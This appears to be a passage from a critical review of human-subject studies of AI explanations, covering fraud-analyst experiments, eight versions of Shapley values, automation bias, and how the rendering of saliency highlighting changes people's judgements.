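The clearest effects were on time. The score cut the average time per payment from 79.2 to 51.3 seconds. Adding SHAP raised it by 16 seconds (p = 0.01), and adding TreeInterpreter raised it by 14 (p = 0.03). LIME's increase of 6 seconds was not significant. These results held in a regression that controlled for each analyst's usual speed and the value of the payment.

Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that the explanations left the merchant worse off, because they slowed the analysts and improved nothing. But much of the reported time comes from an assumed ten minutes per escalation, which accounts for 35 of the 79 seconds in the data-only arm. The score reduced the analysts' reviewing time by only about 6 seconds, and the other 22 seconds of the saving came from fewer escalations. SHAP's slowdown depends less on that assumption, since about 10 of its 16 seconds were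 extra reviewing.

Sixteen seconds of an analyst's time also costs the merchant only 13 cents if the analyst earns $30 an hour, a small fraction of what one point of regret is worth. The experiment measured time precisely but measured regret, which matters more, only roughly.

### What the placebos added

Regret was 9.0% with random features and 9.7% with irrelevant ones, similar to regret with the score alone and no worse than with the real explainers. Irrelevant features slowed analysts down relative to the score alone (p = 0.08). Without the escalation charge, analysts took longest to review in the two placebo arms, though random features and TreeInterpreter nearly tied. Reading extra lines takes time whatever they contain, so the slowdown may not reflect careful thought about the model's reasons.

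Analysts were 11 seconds slower with SHAP than with the random-feature placebo (p = 0.08). The gap comes entirely from escalations, which they made for 3.2% of payments with SHAP and 1.2% with random features (p = 0.03). The researchers ran the arms one after another, with SHAP first among the explanation arms and the placebos last. They note that analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they saw the placebos.

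The analysts also approved more payments as the experiment went on, from 72% with data only to 81% with the score, 83% with SHAP and about 86% in the two placebo arms at the end. Recall fell from about 49% with the score to 30% with irrelevant features (p ≈ 0.01 in a simple test, before any correction for the study's many comparisons). Irrelevant features might have distracted analysts from real signs of fraud, or the analysts might have become readier to approve as testing went on and most payments proved ordinary. The order of the arms makes it impossible to tell which. The same problem affects the most important comparison, between the score with an explanation and the score alone, because every explanation arm came after the score-only arm.

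Comparison with a placebo can also show that an explanation's content matters. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people recruited online to choose the best age for claiming US Social Security benefits in a series of made-up cases. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. A third also received an explanation of how the answer depended on the case, a third received a placebo with no new information, and a third received no explanation. All then took a test of ten new cases without help. Those who had seen real explanations made smaller errors than the placebo group (p = 0.0025) and earned higher bonuses than either other group. The placebo group did no better than the group given no explanation.

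Shymanski and colleagues wrote the useful explanations themselves and designed them to reflect the calculator that produced the answers. Their participants were mostly new to the subject and had a lot to learn. The fraud analysts were experts who could already see the payment's details, and the explainers mainly highlighted some of those details. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a general account of this difference by estimating how much an explanation could improve a decision beyond what the person already achieves. When people judged the sentiment of texts, the explanations contained little information they were not already using, and they improved little. In a deception-detection task, all the explanations improved decisions.

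The fraud explanations may have failed for the same reason, although Amarasinghe and colleagues did not test this. An explanation could still save an expert from searching through a long page of data. That should have shortened the reviews, but none of the three explanations did.

### Confidence and decisions

Analysts said they were sure of their decision for 12% of payments with data only and 24% with the score. Adding the real explanations raised that share by more than ten further points (p < 0.001), and analysts were also more likely to say they had enough information. Yet they escalated no fewer payments and made no better decisions than with the score alone, so the experiment gave no evidence that the extra confidence was justified. A later study with analysts, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), found a similar rise in confidence without a reliable gain in accuracy.

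The placebos did not have this effect. Analysts were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the available information far lower than in any other condition, even though the screen showed the same payment data and score. They had evidently noticed the reasons were poor. Confidence had been rising as the experiment progressed, so practice does not easily explain the drop at the end.

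People without expertise are easier to satisfy. In the Social Security experiment, participants found the placebos as satisfying as the real explanations. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports the same pattern for chess puzzles, where useful explanations led to higher scores than placebos but not to significantly higher satisfaction. A newcomer to pensions or chess has less knowledge to check an explanation against than an analyst who has reviewed thousands of payments and knows that the seconds in a timestamp are no reason to suspect fraud.

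The analysts' ratings were thus good enough to separate real explanations from nonsense, but not to identify an explanation that improves decisions. An evaluation based only on ratings would have recommended all three explainers over the plain score.

### What the analysts asked for

In the interviews, analysts asked for more context on the highlighted features, such as how those features had corresponded to past decisions, so that they could learn when to trust them. They also wanted the explanations to save them time by changing the screen to direct them to the relevant information.

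The first request was for information missing from the lists that analysts saw. "New card, +70" showed how far the feature moved the score, but not how often payments with that feature turned out to be fraud, which an analyst needs more when deciding whether to overrule the model. The other request might eliminate the extra reading time, because highlighting the shipping address where it already appears adds no lines to the page.

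Analysts also said that they normally learn from feedback on their decisions, which the experiment didn't give them. Without it, they couldn't tell whether the explanations were leading them to the right decisions. The researchers suggest that a future study could train analysts in each arm and review their performance before measuring begins.

### Why the conclusion changed

Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the first study found a statistically significant rise in accuracy from explanations. This is a misreading, since Jesus and colleagues reported that the rise was not significant. Neither experiment, then, found that explanations significantly improved decisions.

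The results for the score reversed in the repeat, and the two experiments still conflict when the first is reweighted to the real fraud rate of 15%. At that rate, the analysts' accuracy in the first experiment would have been 77% with data only, almost the same as in the repeat, but only 72% with the score.

The score still does worse than data alone in the first experiment when the results are measured by regret. With the same fraud rate and payments of equal value, regret is 11.6% with data only, 13.8% with the score and between 11.5% and 12.4% with the explainers. Neither the fraud rate used in the calculation nor the new measure can therefore explain why the score helped in the second experiment.

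What changed was how well analysts did when they saw the score. They caught 49% of frauds instead of 25%, and they blocked 12% of legitimate payments instead of 20%. Several causes are possible:

- The mix of payments was closer to what the analysts knew from work. They may have read a score of 560 more sensibly when most payments around it were legitimate.
- They had more practice. Between them they had already reviewed 1,100 payments with a score in the first experiment.
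- The option to escalate may have changed how they handled the remaining payments. It can't have raised the score's accuracy much directly, because they escalated only 2.2% of payments in that arm. Escalations count as correct, and there were more of them with data only.
- The samples were different, and chance may have played a part. The first experiment's evidence that the score did harm was weak to begin with.

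The researchers changed all of these at once, so their results can't separate their effects. A stricter experiment would vary the fraud rate and the escalation button independently, for example by giving analysts batches with 15% or 50% fraud in random order, each with and without the option to escalate. Analysts would have to review many more payments. The repeat is the better guide for a merchant's own decision, because the merchant has little use for knowing how its analysts behave at a fraud rate they never meet.

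### Beyond this merchant

Amarasinghe and colleagues defend using only three analysts by pointing out that no others were available for this work. That is a good answer for the merchant, but not for another company, whose analysts may be less experienced or use a different screen. The regression that adjusted for each analyst's speed does not solve this problem, since it accounts only for differences among the three.

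The payments were also unusual because, again, the model's score was not enough to decide them. Even an accurate list of features explaining why a payment scored 560 and not 540 may be of little use when neither score is a reason to approve or decline it.

Explanations may help more where the model is better at the task than the person. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continually updated analysis of experiments on people working with AI, found that people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The result compares different experiments, so those with explanations may have differed in other ways. The strongest predictor of a gain was whether the AI alone was better at the task than the person alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues tested explanations on the payments where the model was least certain. This merchant needs help with those payments, but explanations are unlikely to show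 their largest benefit there.

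## Eight versions of Shapley values shown on one screen

The two fraud experiments compared explainers that differed in several ways at once, and both ran their stages in a fixed order. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (April 2026), Inês Oliveira e Silva, Sérgio Jesus and colleagues from Feedzai and the University of Porto avoided both problems by comparing eight versions of a single method, Shapley values, and assigning them at random. None of the eight made people significantly more accurate, but several made them more confident. The researchers see this as a sign of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, although they did not report how often people followed a wrong output.

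### The formula

The Shapley contribution of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where *d* is the number of features and the sum covers every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The second bracket is therefore the change in the expected output when *i* joins the set. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

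φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v({}) ] + ½ [ v({1, 2}) − v({2}) ]

A toy fraud model takes two inputs, the number of earlier payment attempts in the past hour and the number of those the bank refused. Its score is 10 × (attempts + refusals)², so a payment that follows four earlier attempts, two of them refused, scores 360.

If the software fills in zero for any count not yet known, the expected score is 0 with nothing known, 160 with only the attempts known and 40 with only the refusals known. Attempts get ½ × 160 + ½ × (360 − 40) = 240 points, and refusals get ½ × 40 + ½ × (360 − 160) = 120.

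### Eight ways to fill a gap

Zero is one of many possible choices. Suppose the company's records contain four equally common kinds of payment: no attempts and no refusals, two attempts and no refusals, two attempts and two refusals, and four attempts and two refusals. The company approves payments that score under 200. The eight versions in the study would explain the same score of 360 as follows, rounded to whole points.

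| Version | What replaces a missing feature | Attempts | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | 240 | 120 |
| Mean baseline | The average in the records | 180 | 90 |
| Uniform | Any value in the feature's range, all equally likely | 167 | 87 |
| Marginal | Values from a random past payment, all missing features together | 150 | 70 |
| Joint-marginal | Values from past payments, each missing feature drawn separately | 160 | 80 |
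| Conditional | Values from past payments that match the known features | 160 | 60 |
| Counterfactual | Values from an altered payment that the company would approve | 200 | 0 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from past payments with scores in a chosen range, here under 200 | 200 | 93 |

The counterfactual row assumes that a search found a payment with two attempts and two refusals, which scores 160. A payment with four attempts and no refusals also scores 160. If the search had found that one first, refusals would have received all 200 points and attempts none.

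The conditional version avoids impossible payments, such as one with two refusals and no attempts, but it can give credit to features the model never uses. For example, a second model might add 100 points for each refusal and not use attempts at all. For the same payment, the marginal version gives refusals 100 points and attempts none. The conditional version gives each of them 50, because four attempts always come with two refusals in these records, so the number of attempts is enough to predict the score.

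Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, considers this a fundamental flaw and recommends the marginal version. Sarpong and Commey match the versions to different questions and want every publication to state which version it uses. The marginal version describes what happens to the output if someone sets a feature to another value, which suits debugging. The conditional version describes what an observer learns about the output from seeing the feature. Neither argument shows which version helps a person review a case, since a fraud analyst is judging the payment and is only indirectly interested in how the model works.

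### One way of computing all eight

Calculating exact Shapley values for the fraud model in this study, which has 54 features, involves 2⁵⁴ sets of features, or about 18 quadrillion. Existing programs take different shortcuts, so comparing them would mix the effects of the definition and the shortcut.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks of the same design to approximate each version. During training, a network estimates the features' contributions for a case. The software adds up the contributions for a few random sets of features and compares each total with the expected output for that set. It then adjusts the network to reduce the differences. The trained network estimates all the contributions for a new case in a single pass, which takes milliseconds.

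The researchers checked the networks against a slow, heavily sampled calculation of the same version. The network picked the correct top feature about 90% of the time for the zero baseline and the filtered conditional version, but only 63% of the time for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual version. Participants in the last two arms therefore often saw a top feature that an accurate calculation would not have put first. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that the differences between versions come from the definitions and not from approximation error, but this is hard to accept for the conditional and counterfactual versions, which had the largest effects on confidence.

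### The screen and the participants

Each case appeared on the same screen, which showed the model's score between 0 and 1, the score's percentile and a plot of the score distribution. Below that, a bar chart showed the four features with the largest contributions, with short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants could also look up the case's raw values and compare them with the rest of the data. They then marked the case as "risk" or "no risk", gave their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. A control arm showed no explanation.

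The cases came from five datasets, covering maternal health, German loans, home equity credit, personal income and card fraud. Each dataset had two models, a logistic regression and a set of boosted decision trees. 37 people completed 3,735 reviews, or about 100 each. An even split across the nine arms would give about 415 reviews per arm.

The abstract mentions professional analysts, but only five of the 37 participants were professionals. Eighteen participants rated their knowledge of machine learning as high, and 25 had experience with Shapley explanations, but at most 38% claimed to know the subject of any given dataset. Most participants knew more about the explainer than about loans or pregnancies, so the study is a better guide to how technical staff respond to these charts than to how fraud analysts do.

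### Mixed-effects models and odds ratios

Some people are nearly always confident, and some cases are hard for everyone. If a confident person reviewed many cases with conditional explanations, a plain average would overstate how much those explanations raised confidence. The researchers therefore used a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that gives each participant, or another group in the data, its own starting level and estimates the effect of each arm on top of it. They also adjusted for the dataset, the model's uncertainty and error on each case, and the participant's experience and practice. This is a clear improvement on the first fraud experiment, whose tests treated every decision as independent.

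The results are mostly *odds ratios*, which multiply the odds of an event. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 50% chance has odds of 1 and an 80% chance has odds of 4. A ratio of 1.58 raises a 50% chance to 1.58/2.58, or 61%, but raises an 80% chance to only 86%. A ratio of 0.57 lowers a 50% chance to 36%. Since confidence had three levels, its ratio applies both to the odds of answering "strong" and to the odds of answering at least "moderate".

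### More confident but no more accurate

The accuracy and confidence ratios compare each version with the control arm. The clarity ratios compare each version with the average explanation, because participants without an explanation had nothing to rate.

| Version | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
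| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version had a significant effect on accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the joint-marginal version runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right on 75% of cases without an explanation, they could be right on anywhere from 71% to 84% with one. As in the fraud experiments, a useful improvement could have gone undetected.

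The conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline versions raised confidence, and their effects would remain significant after a simple correction for eight comparisons. The filtered conditional version's effect would not, and the other four were not significant even without the correction. The abstract's statement that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is therefore too strong. Explanations also did not raise confidence in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), where two groups given different explanations of an AI system's advice averaged 5.78 and 5.70 out of 7 for confidence, and a group given no explanation averaged 5.78.

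The difficulty of the case mattered more than the explanation. Greater model uncertainty went with much lower confidence (odds ratio 0.44 per step on the researchers' scale) and lower clarity (0.68), even though the chart format stayed the same.

Participants found the joint-marginal version the clearest. The researchers suggest that its logic, which sticks closely to the model, may be easier for people to follow. But participants saw only bars and short sentences and did not know which version had produced them, so they were more likely reacting to the listed features or the lengths of the bars. The marginal version works in almost the same way, yet participants did not rate it significantly clearer than average.

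The researchers recommend the marginal, joint-marginal and conditional versions for clarity, but warn that the conditional version inflates confidence. Of these three, only the joint-marginal version has good evidence for its clarity, and its effect on confidence was small.

The typical review took 16% longer with the zero baseline than with no explanation, and 11% longer with the uniform version. These are two of the three versions that participants found confusing, so in this respect the clarity ratings agree with the review times. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that the choice of version had no meaningful effect on review time, but they emphasise the slowest reviews, for which this is true.

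### Computed metrics and the direction of sparsity

The researchers also scored all eight versions with computed metrics. One measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain as features are removed from a case in order of importance, and another measures how quickly it regains certainty as they are added back. Others measure how much the explanation changes when the case changes slightly, and how much it differs between cases on opposite sides of the decision threshold.

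A company that relied on these scores could easily have picked a version that people dislike. The zero baseline ranked first on the removal test but last on clarity. The filtered conditional version ranked first on the adding-back test (0.95 out of 1), but people found it confusing. When the researchers compared individual cases, no metric was positively associated with clarity or confidence.

This is good evidence against using such metrics to predict what people will find clear. It is weaker evidence against the metrics themselves, since several are meant to measure faithfulness, and a faithful explanation of a complicated model may well be confusing. The researchers also describe the metrics as unrelated to "decision utility", but they compared the metrics only with clarity and confidence, not accuracy.

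They single out *sparsity*, the degree to which a few features carry most of the explanation, and report that sparser explanations went with lower confidence. This would contradict the common advice to keep explanations short, but their measure gives sparser explanations lower numbers. It divides the sum of the absolute contributions by the square root of the sum of their squares. If one feature has all 100 points and three have none, the result is 100/100 = 1. If four features have 25 points each, it is 100/50 = 2.

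If the researchers used this number unchanged in their regression, a negative coefficient would mean that sparser explanations went with *higher* confidence, the reverse of their conclusion. They may have flipped the sign first, but they do not say so. The averages hardly help settle this, because the conditional version was the least sparse and raised confidence most, which supports their conclusion, but the uniform version was the next least sparse and had almost no effect.

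Either way, we can learn little from this finding about short versus long explanations, because everyone saw four bars. Those bars accounted for most of the model's output when the explanation was sparse, but when it was less sparse they accounted for less and were probably closer in length.

### Is this automation bias?

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes automation bias as favouring automated recommendations over one's own judgement even when better information contradicts them. The bias leads people to act on wrong recommendations (errors of commission) and to miss problems because the system did not flag them (errors of omission).

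To measure the first kind, researchers need to know what people do when the system is wrong. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI system's estimates. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right the first time switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice. Measuring agreement alone is not enough, because people should agree with an AI when it is right. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) nevertheless uses the share of parole decisions that matched the AI's as its measure of automation bias.

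Oliveira e Silva and colleagues looked for automation bias in the gap between confidence and accuracy. They do not report the share of wrong model outputs that participants accepted, either in the main results or in the appendices. The study's public code, Feedzai's *SHAP Value Function Evaluation*, includes scripts that analyze accuracy, confidence, clarity and response time.

The closest evidence is that participants were far less accurate when the model's score was further from the truth (an odds ratio of 0.19). They may have followed the bad scores, or those cases may have been hard for anyone. The researchers could learn more by checking whether accuracy on these cases fell further with an explanation than without one. This is still possible because the study's software logged the model's output, the explainer and the decision for every review.

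Automation bias could be present even though accuracy did not change. Suppose that, over 100 cases, an explanation leads people to accept two more correct outputs and two more wrong ones. Their accuracy stays the same, but they are worse at spotting errors. Bansal and colleagues found something like this in 2021, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations from an AI, and accuracy was no better than when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people also relied more on the AI when it gave explanations, and much of the increase came from cases where it was wrong.

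So the researchers' suspicion is reasonable, but confidence is a poor way to test it, because a person who is surer after reading an explanation may be surer that the model is right or that it is wrong. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts who were confident while using the AI relied on it more, but experts who had been confident without it relied on it less. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Explanations raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 with no gain in accuracy. For each extra point of confidence people had before seeing the AI's answer, their odds of switching to a conflicting recommendation were 42% lower.

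Who took part also matters here. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that fitted their work. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the decision. Even if the 37 participants did follow wrong outputs more often, professional analysts might not.

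### OpenHEXAI

In *OpenHEXAI*, Ma, Lai and colleagues (2024) measured reliance on wrong outputs directly. OpenHEXAI is free software for running experiments like these. It offers six explainers through one web interface, with seven datasets and two trained models for each dataset. The researchers used it to test LIME, SHAP and two derivative-based explainers, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, on 371 people recruited online. Each person took part in one arm and judged 20 cases, either German loan applicants or former prisoners who might reoffend. Each task had two control arms, one that showed only the data and one that added the model's prediction.

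| What participants saw (loans) | Accuracy | Followed a wrong prediction | Rejected a correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 49.7% | 19.2% | 31.2% |
| Data and prediction | 62.4% | 23.4% | 14.3% |
| Data, prediction and LIME | 60.2% | 26.9% | 12.9% |
| Data, prediction and SHAP | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Data, prediction and SmoothGrad | 55.2% | 29.0% | 15.8% |
| Data, prediction and Integrated Gradients | 73.7% | 16.8% | 9.5% |

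The last two columns are shares of all decisions, so each row adds up to about 100%. People in the data-only arm never saw a prediction, but 19.2% of their decisions matched an incorrect prediction by coincidence. Without this baseline, a reader might attribute all 19.8% in the SHAP arm to misplaced trust.

With SHAP or Integrated Gradients, people did better than the model alone (67.5%), a result that none of the fraud experiments came close to. But participants in the SHAP arm spent an average of only 3.7 seconds on each case, which is very little time to work out which predictions to reject. The published standard errors also treat one person's 20 decisions as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are. A mixed-effects model would have been the right choice here too.

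People's confidence in their decisions did not indicate how often they followed wrong predictions. Among the groups that saw a prediction, people shown Integrated Gradients followed wrong ones least often on both tasks. Their confidence was the lowest of those groups on loans (3.40 out of 5) and the highest on reoffending (3.90), though with about 30 people per group, such differences could be due to chance.

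The gains in accuracy did not carry over to the second task either. On the reoffending task, accuracy was between 53% and 58% in every arm, while the model alone reached 59.5%. From their results, Ma and colleagues estimated that a future study would need 154 participants to detect differences in accuracy between the six arms on the loan task, and 22,395 on the reoffending task.

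## One explanation drawn in different ways

The eight Shapley versions produced different numbers but were all shown in the same style of bar chart. Several teams have run the reverse experiment, drawing the same numbers in different ways, and people often responded differently to each drawing. Feedback on an explanation is therefore partly feedback on its rendering, and the choice of colour scale, which is not part of any explainer, can change how explainers rank.

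### Identical scores, different colours

Suppose two explainers agree on the score of every word in a set of restaurant reviews. Both highlight words in red, with a saturation from 0 (white) to 1 (full red). Explainer A calculates the saturation by dividing each word's score by the largest score in all the reviews, here 0.405. Explainer B divides it by the largest score in the same sentence.

| Sentence | Word | Score from both | Saturation with A | Saturation with B |
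|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friendly staff helped us | friendly | 0.20 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| The friendly staff helped us | staff | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| We arrived on Tuesday | arrived | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| We arrived on Tuesday | Tuesday | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The word "arrived" looks as important as "friendly" in drawing B but irrelevant in drawing A. If researchers ask people which explanation is easier to see, they may well choose B. If researchers ask them to find the words that matter most across many reviews, they will do better with A. Researchers couldn't learn anything about the explainers from either result, because the explainers' scores are the same.

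In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) multiplied every SHAP value by 1/0.405 to use the full range of colour, because 0.405 was the largest value in their data. This is a reasonable choice, but it makes every highlight about two and a half times as strong.

The choice of colors matters too. SHAP's own plots use red for features that raise the output and blue for those that lower it. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) noticed that participants found this counterintuitive when the model approved or rejected loans, because red marked the reasons for approval.

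### Rating highlighted words

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people read highlighted text as its designers intend. They told 50 online workers that a model was judging the sentiment of reviews. Each worker saw 150 short sentences with words highlighted in red and rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence was to the model. This produced 7,500 ratings.

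The software coloured each word at a random saturation instead of using a model's output. It drew new saturations for each worker, so the colours had no connection with a word's length, position or meaning. Nobody can say what rating a saturation of 0.5 deserves, but with random colours the researchers only needed to assume that two equally red words should get the same rating, whether they have three letters or eight.

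To separate the influences, they fitted an *ordinal generalized additive mixed model*, which gives each rated word a total on a hidden scale:

μ = f₁(saturation) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + terms for the worker and the sentence

Each *f* is a smooth curve estimated from the data, so an effect can rise and then fall. A penalty flattens any curve that the data do not support. The worker terms adjust for people's rating habits, as in any mixed-effects model. Six estimated cut points (−1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.10 and 9.22) divide the scale into the seven ratings. For example, a total between 3.29 and 5.15 corresponds to a 4. The model also allows for random variation, so a word with a total of 5.0 has about a 46% chance of a rating of 5 or more. If the word's length raised the total to 5.5, the chance would be about 59%.

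Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. Five other things also had significant effects:

- **Word length.** Ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. A longer word has a larger patch of colour, which may explain the rise but not the fall.
- **Sentence length.** Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- **Rank.** A word got a lower rating if more of the other words in its sentence had stronger colours, even when its own colour was the same.
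- **Sentiment.** Strongly positive and strongly negative words got higher ratings than mild ones.
- **Order.** Ratings crept up over the 150 sentences.

Some of these judgements are not clearly mistakes. Workers had no fixed reference for the strongest possible red, so it was sensible to compare a word with its neighbours. One worker gave "Absolutely" a 3 because it was the third darkest of four shades. A word in a long sentence may also account for a smaller share of the total importance. But there is no similar justification for rating words differently because of their length.

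The effect of sentiment is the most worrying for anyone ranking explainers. Workers were asked what had influenced the model, but their answers partly reflected what they themselves would have considered important. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why punctuation would be important. An explainer that highlights the words people expect will therefore seem to communicate better than one that accurately highlights a full stop.

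Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, who saw sentences from a supposed fact-checking model. Word length, sentence length and order had effects again, but rank and word frequency did not. A word entirely in capitals also gained 1.9 on the hidden scale, or roughly one rating point, although the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.048). A third experiment used real scores from Integrated Gradients and found effects of word length, rank and word frequency, so word length was the only distortion found in all three experiments.

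Jacovi and colleagues found the same result a fourth time, with 100 online workers and sentences from Wikipedia. They also found that a word's neighbours affect its rating. When the colours were random, the rating of "York" moved towards the colour of "New" on its left, because the two words form a phrase, whereas an unrelated neighbour moved a rating away from that neighbour's colour. Neighbours also affected ratings when the colours came from SHAP, but the pattern was different.

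### Bars and corrected colours

The third experiment by Schuff and colleagues also tested two possible remedies. Each of 60 workers saw 50 sentences with ordinary highlighting, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with a bar for each word.

The bars all had the same width, ran from 0 to 1 and stood apart from the text, so a long word had no more ink than a short one. The correction used the fitted model to predict how important each word would look. For a word with saturation *s* in context *x*, the predicted bias is

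b = u(s, x) − u(s, x_ref)

where *u* is the predicted impression and *x_ref* is a fixed reference context. The software lightens a word if *b* is positive and darkens it if *b* is negative. Since changing one word alters the ranks of the others, it goes through the sentence many times.

Bars completely removed the effect of word length but not the effect of rank, which the researchers had expected a fixed scale to remove. Corrected colours removed the upward drift over the session but replaced the old word-length bias with a new one. Neither change helped with most of the other distortions.

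Corrected colours also raised ratings overall, by 1.1 on the hidden scale, possibly because of the reference context. Schuff and colleagues chose this context from random combinations of word and sentence features. It describes a word of 24.6 characters, although they had excluded words of 20 or more characters when fitting the model. An unrealistic reference could easily push most colours in the same direction.

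Bars may be more accurate, but people do not necessarily like them. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to sort 1,000 research articles by study type. The explanations showed a model's attention weights, which govern how much it draws on each word. Depending on the article, the weights appeared as background colour, text darkness or a bar under each word. Across the four main types of article, the experts rated the helpfulness of bars at 1.6 to 1.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.0 to 2.6 for the alternatives that scored significantly higher. Bars also caused the most frustration (49 on a 100-point scale, against 30 for background colour).

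The two findings are compatible because Schuff and colleagues measured whether irrelevant features distorted people's reading, while Carvallo and colleagues measured how helpful the highlighting seemed. Bars placed between lines of text may also be more tiring to read than bars in a separate chart. But a team that chose its format by ratings alone would pick coloured backgrounds, even though word length misled people in that format.

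### An early warning from captions

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) built an image test with a known answer. They trained models on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, most of which had a caption printed on them. They then tested each model on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it had relied on the picture rather than the caption.

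Fifty online workers each did six tasks. In each task they looked at four pictures with saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption had been to the model. Their ratings identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With only about 300 judgements, that is indistinguishable from guessing. Workers were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

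The maps came from two explainers, and whenever one conveyed the right answer, the other did not, so the scores made a difference. Kim and colleagues did not vary how the maps were drawn, so their experiment can't separate poor scores from poor drawing or from readers' mistakes. They also proposed an alternative, TCAV, which calculates how strongly a chosen concept, such as stripes, affects a model's output. TCAV's scores matched the models' behaviour well, but the workers never had to interpret them, so the experiment does not show that people would have understood TCAV better.

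### Masks, contours and heatmaps

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) compared three ways of drawing saliency maps. They made the maps with Grad-CAM, a derivative-based explainer that marks broad regions instead of single pixels, and split 90 people equally between the three formats. A *mask* shows only the parts of the image that score above a threshold. *Contours* join points with equal scores, like the height lines on a hiking map. A *heatmap* gives every point a colour.

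Each format also needs a range of values to display. For a heatmap, a score *t* between 0 and 1 becomes

- 0 if t ≤ p₀
- (t − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀) if t lies between p₀ and p₁
- 1 if t > p₁

A point that scores 0.4 has medium brightness if the range is 0 to 1, full brightness if the range is 0 to 0.3, and the lowest brightness if the range is 0.5 to 1. In a mask, p₀ and p₁ are the same.

In each of 60 trials, participants saw nine versions of one map, drawn with different ranges, and selected every version that captured a given object well. The researchers mostly chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly, because a map that is obviously right or wrong looks that way in any format. They measured fit by *overlap*, the area shared by the map and the object divided by the total area they cover together.

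| Format | Versions accepted (of 9) when the map was too large | Extra versions accepted per 0.1 of overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 2.6 | 0.44 |
| Contours | 4.2 | 0.85 |
| Heatmap | 3.9 | 0.80 |

When the overlap was poor, the format hardly mattered. As the overlap improved, people became more willing to accept contours and heatmaps than masks. For one picture of a polar bear, one participant accepted six heatmaps, while another accepted only three masks made from the same scores. People can disregard the faint parts of a heatmap, but a mask shows everything above the threshold equally strongly.

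The comparison between masks and contours is the fairest, because Zhao and colleagues took the cut-offs for both from the same nine intervals. Heatmaps have two settings, so the number people accepted depends partly on which nine combinations they saw.

Participants also accepted more versions of maps that covered too much (3.6 of 9) than of maps that covered too little (2.4). They preferred a higher cut-off when the map was too large, since this trimmed it, and a lower one when it was too small. If one explainer tends to produce broad maps and another narrow ones, using the same cut-off for both can therefore affect which looks better.

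Good alignment is also no proof of faithfulness, since a model may really have relied on the background.

### Colour scales and visual impairment

In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) changed only the colours of the heatmaps. They developed CUE, a theory of how people perceive, comprehend and interpret an explanation, and tested it on 455 online workers. Of these, 78 reported a visual impairment, including 55 with colour blindness. Each worker saw 16 images with heatmaps and judged whether the model had classified each image correctly.

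The heatmaps came from LIME, Grad-CAM or LRP, which traces the model's output back through the network and divides it among the pixels. Each worker saw heatmaps from only one explainer, but in all three colour scales. Two of the scales, BWR and Coolwarm, run from blue to red. The third, Cividis, is meant for people with colour vision deficiency.

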